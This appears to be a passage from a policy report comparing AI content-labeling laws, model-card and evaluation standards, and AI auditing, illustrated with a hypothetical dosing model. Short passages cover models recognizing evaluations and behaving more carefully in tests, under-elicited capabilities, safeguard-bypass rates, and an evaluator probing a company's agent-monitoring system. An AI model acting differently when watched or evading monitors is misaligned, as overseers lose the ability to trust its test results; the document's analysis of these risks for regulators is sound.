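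Industry's public response has been polite. *Trust Traceability and Transparency* (2026), by AMCHAM India, an association of American companies in India, called the amendments well-intentioned and said they made India a global leader. Companies that need a ministry's goodwill have reason to offer such praise, so it is weak evidence that they find the rules easy to follow.

The ministry then proposed going much further. A draft of March 30, 2026, would require platforms to follow its advisories, guidelines and codes of practice to keep their immunity. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that platforms could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without legal consequence. The draft would thus let officials make any of their own voluntary guidance a condition of immunity without involving a legislature or standards body. In its *GNI Statement on India's Draft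 IT Amendment Rules 2026*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, warned of more censorship and weaker due process. The Indian digital rights group SFLC.in asked the ministry to withdraw the entire draft.

In August an official said the ministry might bring this part of the draft into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry does not appear to have done so yet. Another proposal would require labels on synthetic videos to stay visible throughout, according to Chambers and Partners' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT Rules*.

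### Free speech objections

The first draft of the labeling rule, in October 2025, would have required a label covering 10% of a picture or the first 10% of an audio clip. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) objected that journalists and artists with little money use AI for captions, translation and ordinary editing. It feared that the draft would stigmatize their work and lead platforms to remove some of it as a precaution. The ministry addressed much of this objection in the final rules by adding the exceptions and replacing the 10% requirement with a "prominent" label.

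The short deadlines are harder to defend. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports concern that platforms will rely on automated systems that can't tell a malicious deepfake from parody or political commentary. Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a video had gone viral. They have a point, since a fake video of a riot can do most of its damage in an afternoon. But the same deadline applies to a satirical video that could safely stay up during review.

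As under the DMCA, a platform risks more by leaving up a doubtful video than by removing a lawful one. The ministry has confirmed that a platform keeps its immunity when it removes material to comply with the rules, even if it uses automated tools. Nobody seems to have measured how many lawful videos Indian users have lost since February.

### Direct mandates

| Law | Main duty | Consequence of ignoring it | Start date |
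|---|---|---|---|
| India's amended IT Rules | Intermediaries label and mark synthetic media | Loss of immunity | February 20, 2026 |
| California, AI providers | Add a hidden mark and offer a free verification tool | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | August 2, 2026 |
| California, large platforms | Display provenance data and don't knowingly strip it | The same | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers mark AI output; some users disclose it | Fines | August 2, 2026 |
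| China's labeling measures | AI services add visible and hidden labels; platforms check for them | Action by regulators | September 1, 2025 |

California's AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but AB 853 delayed it to August and added duties for platforms. Governor Newsom signed two more amendments on September 30. One of them, SB 1000, took effect immediately. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), it extends the act from AI systems with more than a million monthly users to any generative AI system the public can use in the state, and drops the requirement to offer users a visible label. The hidden mark must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, and be compatible with widely recognized industry standards.

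The act doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA is the obvious choice. The video company Synthesia already tells customers in *What does the EU AI Act Article 50 mean* that its C2PA marks satisfy both the European and Californian marking duties. That may be optimistic for California, where the mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove." Ordinary C2PA metadata is neither, so a careful company would add a watermark.

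The platform duties address the problem that India's rule leaves unclear. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies a picture as AI-generated or as coming from a camera, and let users inspect the data. It can't knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. These duties apply only to data that follows a widely adopted specification from "an established standards-setting body," so a platform that wanted to resist them could argue that an industry coalition isn't such a body.

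The penalty is modest for a company of that size. If a court counted one violation a day, a platform that stripped records for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Losing immunity in India could cost far more but is much less certain to happen.

From January, sites that let Californians download AI models also can't knowingly offer models that don't add the required marks, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. This closes part of a gap, but someone who has already downloaded a model can still try to disable the marking.

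In the EU, Article 50 requires companies that build image generators to make their output detectable by machines, and businesses that publish certain AI content, such as deepfakes, to disclose this to the public. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (California State Senate, 2026) reports that the chairs of the group that drafted the marking section of the EU's transparency code said California's act helped them write it. Like the code for general-purpose models, the transparency code gives companies that follow it no presumption of conformity.

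China's rules give platforms the most detailed instructions. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for identifying synthetic content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025, in translation) requires a platform to check a file's metadata first. If the metadata identifies the file as synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it *is* synthetic. If only the uploader says so, the platform tells them that it *may be*. If neither does but the platform detects traces of AI, it warns them that the file is *suspected* to be synthetic. These three labels are more accurate than a single one because they show viewers how good the evidence is. China's rules also cover AI-written text, which India's do not.

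### American bills on platform immunity

Congress would find it hard to copy India's approach, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act already protects American platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts. Platforms would therefore have little reason to adopt C2PA in exchange for immunity.

The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would class that right as intellectual property, so Section 230 would not shield platforms from the new liability. A platform could instead protect itself by removing replicas after a notice and using digital fingerprints to catch further copies.

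A fingerprint only helps a platform recognize a file it has already seen, and does not record who made the file or how. The bill would therefore encourage matching systems like YouTube's Content ID but do little for C2PA. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Tests of labeling on platforms

The best recent test appears in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* dates the study to March 2026. A reporter made more than 200 images and videos with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

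Some of the failures came from companies using different marks. Instagram recognized some images from Meta's AI tool, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. IPTC, which maintains its own metadata standard, says Meta uses an IPTC field that the other platforms weren't reading, whereas OpenAI and Google use C2PA. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that it did not seem to be adding C2PA records to its own AI images. TikTok joined the committee in July, but Meta's example suggests that membership is not good evidence of adoption.

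The results probably overstate how well labels work against deception. The reporter used mainstream tools whose makers had promised to mark their output, and a fraudster can choose a tool that adds no mark. Indicator also counted labels rather than checking whether the C2PA record survived. According to Make Influence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, Instagram can read a record, use it to add a label and then discard it, so anyone who downloads the picture gets no record. In a June 2026 analysis cited on the same page, RAND argued that it was unrealistic to expect every company between the camera and the viewer to preserve the data.

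David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator the results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously." He has an interest in that conclusion, but Instagram's 14% is hard to dismiss.

### Immunity compared with mandates

There is no good evidence yet on whether conditional immunity produces more or less adoption than mandates. Every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share of AI content in March than in Indicator's first audit the previous October. But China's rules had started in September 2025, and both AB 853 and India's first draft came in October. India's final rules took effect weeks before the second audit, and the European and Californian duties were months from taking effect. A company that improved its labels that winter could have been responding to any of these, or to the bad publicity from the first audit.

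California's platform duties start on January 1, 2027, which will allow a much better test. Researchers could post the same marked files from accounts in India, California and somewhere with no such law, once in December 2026 and again in spring 2027. They would record whether each platform added a label and whether a downloaded copy still had its C2PA record. Higher rates in India in December would suggest that the threat of losing immunity works, and a jump in California alone would be good evidence that the mandate works. If rates rose everywhere at once, the result would be harder to interpret, because a platform might have built one system for all its users.

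To find out whether the labels protect anyone, researchers would also need to count how many people fell for fake videos before and after the rules took effect. The counts would need to include videos made with tools that leave no mark for a platform to read.

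## Studies of model cards and evaluations as legal standards

Under any safe harbor, someone has to decide whether the developer met the standard. Software can do much of the checking for C2PA by verifying the file's signed record, but a judge or certifier assessing model cards and evaluations would have to rely on human readers and testers, who often disagree.

### Model cards since 2019

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained models. They wanted developers to state what a model was for and to report its performance separately for different groups of people, so that a good average could not hide bad results for some groups. A model card of this kind would have reported Larkfield's dosing results for kidney patients separately.

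The model card format spread partly through Hugging Face, which gives developers a template, but many developers leave the most useful parts blank. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues, who found that environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among the sections developers completed least often.

Cards also have no common structure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. The paper also scored 50 models on a checklist that gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest gaps were in deceptive behavior, false statements and child safety. Scoring all 50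 models cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to check whether cards cover the required topics, though checking whether the contents are true would cost far more.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known audit of AI companies' disclosures is an annual index that awards a point for each of 100 items a company makes public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item independently, then settled their differences. Companies could respond to their first scores, and their responses raised the average by almost 10 points.

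The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies' behavior changed less than the drop suggests, because the researchers made some items stricter, kept only nine items unchanged and added new companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

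The items on testing matter most for a safe harbor:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, run before release and published with the model | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Evidence on how well its safety measures work | 3 |
| How far its training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

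The last row weakens the first, because a model that saw the questions during training can score well without having the skill. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability and risk results differ because good capability scores help sell a model, while reporting risks could invite lawsuits. A safe harbor for model cards would address that fear of lawsuits. Business customers may also encourage disclosure, since the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses.

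The two scorers initially agreed on 89.4% of items. This is good for research, but it would be a problem for a law that protects only developers that satisfy every item. If a statute listed ten such items and disagreements were independent, two trained readers would agree on all ten only about a third of the time. Legislators could make agreement more likely by leaving out the vaguest items.

The choice of checklist matters even more. xAI ranked among the best companies in one study and tied for last in the other. The studies probably covered different xAI models, and they used different criteria, since the index gives a third of its points to matters such as training data and computing. A judge applying a statute that required an "adequate" card could cite these studies to rule for or against xAI.

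Neither study covers much of what happens after a court or regulator receives a private disclosure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor such disclosures. The report draws on more than 150 documents and finds uneven progress among 13 providers in publishing the effects of their models, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). A confidential filing might satisfy a safe harbor even though a doctor choosing a prescription model could not read it.

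### A complete card with little in it

Suppose a statute protects any developer whose card covers intended use, training data, test results and limits. Larkfield could publish this one:

| Required section | Larkfield's entry | What a doctor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Helps clinicians draft prescriptions." | Which drugs and patients Larkfield tested |
| Training data | "Licensed, public and synthetic medical text." | Whether it included dosing for kidney patients |
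| Test results | "94% on a medical licensing exam." | How often the model drafts an overdose |
| Limits | "May make mistakes. Verify all output." | Which mistakes, and for whom |

A clerk would tick every box for a model card whose entries were true but too broad to be informative. Earlier editions of the transparency index had the same weakness. A company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation," so the researchers now ask which capabilities the company specifically trained the model to have.

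An outside audit might not expose the problems with Larkfield's card, because an auditor who read only the company's paperwork would find nothing missing. *PASTA* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checks, notes that most regulatory audits of AI rely mainly on documentation, and that developers can fill in card templates quickly without disclosing sensitive data.

The legislature could instead require a number, such as how often the model drafts a dose above the safe maximum for patients with poor kidney function. That would make the card much more useful, but only if Larkfield got the number from a good test.

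### What an evaluation standard has to specify

A law that requires "appropriate testing" leaves nearly everything to argument. To be enforceable, it would need something like the right-hand column:

| Element | Vague version | Version a court could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Medical errors | Overdoses in patients with poor kidney function |
| Test | A suitable benchmark | 3,000 unpublished cases, graded by pharmacists |
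| Effort | Reasonable testing | The hospital's own settings, plus 100 hours of trying to provoke errors |
| Pass mark | Acceptable performance | No overdoses in the 3,000 cases |
| Independence | A third party | A tester whom the developer neither picks nor pays directly |
| Retesting | Periodic | After every model update, and at least twice a year |

The tester's effort affects the result of an evaluation and is easy to overlook. A tester who writes poor prompts may conclude that a model can't help someone build a weapon, when a more persistent user could get that help. Drawing out a model's full abilities is usually called capability elicitation. A developer that needs a low score on a dangerous skill has a reason to prefer a tester who doesn't try very hard.

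*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes how often attackers get past a model's safeguards in one attempt from how often they succeed within 100 attempts. For GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3, it found a reported rate for one attempt but only an estimate for 100. If a standard did not specify the number of attempts, a developer could report the lower rate.

The pass mark also has to allow for luck. Suppose the law permits one overdose per 1,000 prescriptions, and Larkfield's model makes two. On a test of 500 cases, the model would have about a 37% chance of making no errors. If Larkfield could take five such tests with fresh cases and submit only the best result, the chance of submitting one with no errors would be about 90%. With 3,000 cases and one attempt, the chance falls to about 1 in 400. But a model exactly at the legal limit would also fail that test 95% of the time,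 so to pass reliably, developers would need models considerably safer than the law required.

Even an honest evaluation result can quickly become outdated. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model's answer to a given prompt can change after an update, under new settings or by chance, and concludes that evaluation has to be continuous. Fathom hoped to become a certifier and would benefit from repeat business, but the technical point is sound.

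*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognized a dosing exam might be more careful in the exam than in the hospital, so the exam should look as much as possible like real patient records.

### What the current testing guidance leaves out

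In July 2026, AI testing bodies from ten governments, including the United States, Britain and the EU, published joint advice in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, record each change to the test and check automated grading against human judgment. It also warns against "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score too highly to be told apart. EvalSafetyGap similarly found that capability scores fell within a narrow range, while measures of behavior and disclosure varied more.

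A certifier could turn much of this advice into a checklist. But the document covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of AI agents and of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help a court decide what result should count as passing.

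*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, likewise sets no passing score, because what counts as good enough depends on the jurisdiction and the use. A legislature that wants a passing score will therefore have to set one or appoint someone to do it.

Keeping the questions secret helps prevent developers from training on them. In July 2026, NIST started *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a program that runs volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment. It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which is very different from a dosing test. Secrecy would also cause difficulty in court, because the patient's lawyer would want to see the questions behind the test result Larkfield relied on in its defense.

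### The state of AI auditing

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, California's bill on auditors. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes their complaint that the field lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The groups had an interest in saying so, because a shortage of auditors is an argument against compulsory audits.

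In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who support auditing, gave a similar but less dismissive account of the field as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers sometimes didn't name them. Tests were typically one-off, although companies kept updating their systems. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that test or insure AI, so they had little reason to make the field look weak.

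Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's own statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. A court could therefore treat even a very good audit as evidence, but not as proof that the developer had hidden nothing.

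Access has improved since then. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two cases in which evaluators worked inside a company:

- In March 2026, one employee of the testing organization METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses.
- After the July attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

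Both companies' chief executives have since promised to host evaluators with access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues want this access to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. They acknowledge that developers worry about the legal risk if evaluators find wrongdoing. Legal protection might make a developer more willing to let evaluators in, but the public would lose more than it gained if the protection also covered whatever they found.

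Assessors' independence is harder to arrange than their access. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate," which leaves much of the choice to developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that there is no suitable way to pay for independent assessments and proposes that frontier companies pool their money. A pool would help make testers independent if someone other than the companies chose them.

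### New rules for auditors

AB 1405 became law in September 2026, despite the trade groups' letter. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign and date their reports, avoid interests that would reasonably impair their independence, and not negotiate for a job with a client during its audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a client's staff for a year after the audit and from auditing a company that had employed them in the year before. The final summary doesn't mention these one-year restrictions.

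The summary doesn't mention an exam either, so registration may be weak evidence that an auditor can test a model. The law's scope is also narrow. Xinhua reports that it covers assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor might confirm that Larkfield has a procedure for testing doses without testing the model on any doses.

Illinois will need auditors a year before California's registration deadline. Its law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Accountants have such standards, but few exist for judging a frontier developer's safety work. The first auditors will therefore have considerable freedom to decide what the law means.

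### NIST's testing center

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and writes guidance, is the obvious source of better standards. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and its British counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is good evidence that evaluations can make models safer. But these evaluators were government experts with unusual access, so the finding might not apply to private testers whom developers hire to obtain a legal benefit.

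In March 2026, CAISI's priorities were mostly American competitiveness and security. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists supporting AI adoption and tracking competition with China among the center's goals, but not licensing private auditors. In May, the center expanded its agreements to test models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026).

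A month later, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report of such an order. If the order exists and is still in force, developers, courts and private testers have lost a useful point of comparison. The center, whose name NIST now abbreviates as CAISSI, still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring how much advanced AI increases what people can do. That draft could eventually fill one of the gaps in the ten governments' advice.

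### Whether legal weight would freeze weak methods

The Business Software Alliance opposed California's two audit laws partly because national and international standards are still developing. The worry is reasonable, since OSHA still enforces chemical limits based on a list from 1968, and AI tests become outdated much faster than chemistry does. Evaluation Cards itself warns that its format could entrench today's ideas about what makes an evaluation complete, which come disproportionately from work on English-language and frontier models.

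In 2024, Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement, but it did not think it was obvious which standards would work and wanted to learn from prototypes. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory outside testing of the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

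Supporters of giving evaluations legal weight reply that few people will pay for better methods until the results matter. The trade groups' letter unintentionally supports this argument. If companies oppose audit requirements because there are too few qualified auditors, and few people train as auditors because nobody requires audits, both the requirements and the auditors could be delayed indefinitely. Aviation offers some encouragement. Brundage and colleagues recount that industry leaders championed the 1926 law that introduced some compulsory certification, and that the government tightened its standards decades later. But this followed disasters such as the 1956 Grand Canyon crash.

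Giving evaluations legal weight would probably bring in money, but money alone won't produce better tests. If a statute names the 500-case test, Larkfield has no legal reason to fund the 3,000-case one, and a certifier has no reason to develop a better test.

A legislature could reduce this danger by writing into law only the requirements that go out of date slowly, such as access, independence, unpublished questions and retesting. An expert body could then choose the tests and set an expiry date for each. Developers would lose some of the certainty that makes a safe harbor attractive. Until the methods improve, treating an evaluation as evidence, as SB 813 treats audits, seems safer. A jury can then give a demanding test more weight than an easy one, although developers will have less incentive to test.

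### Ranking the three standards by ease of checking

| Standard | What a clerk or software can check | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Content provenance | Whether a valid record is attached and matches the file | Whether the record's claims are true, and how well a watermark survives |
| 2. Model cards | Whether the developer published every section on time | Whether the entries are accurate and specific enough to be useful |
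| 3. Evaluations | Whether a signed report exists for the right model version | Whether the test was relevant, the tester tried hard enough and the result still holds |

For Larkfield's patients, the order of usefulness is nearly the reverse. A provenance record would not prevent an overdose, and a vague model card would do little more to prevent one, but a demanding dosing test could reveal the fault before a doctor used the model. A legislature could combine the card and the test by requiring the card to state the result of a specified independent test. A clerk could then confirm that the card included the result, and the experts in a lawsuit could concentrate on how the tester got it.
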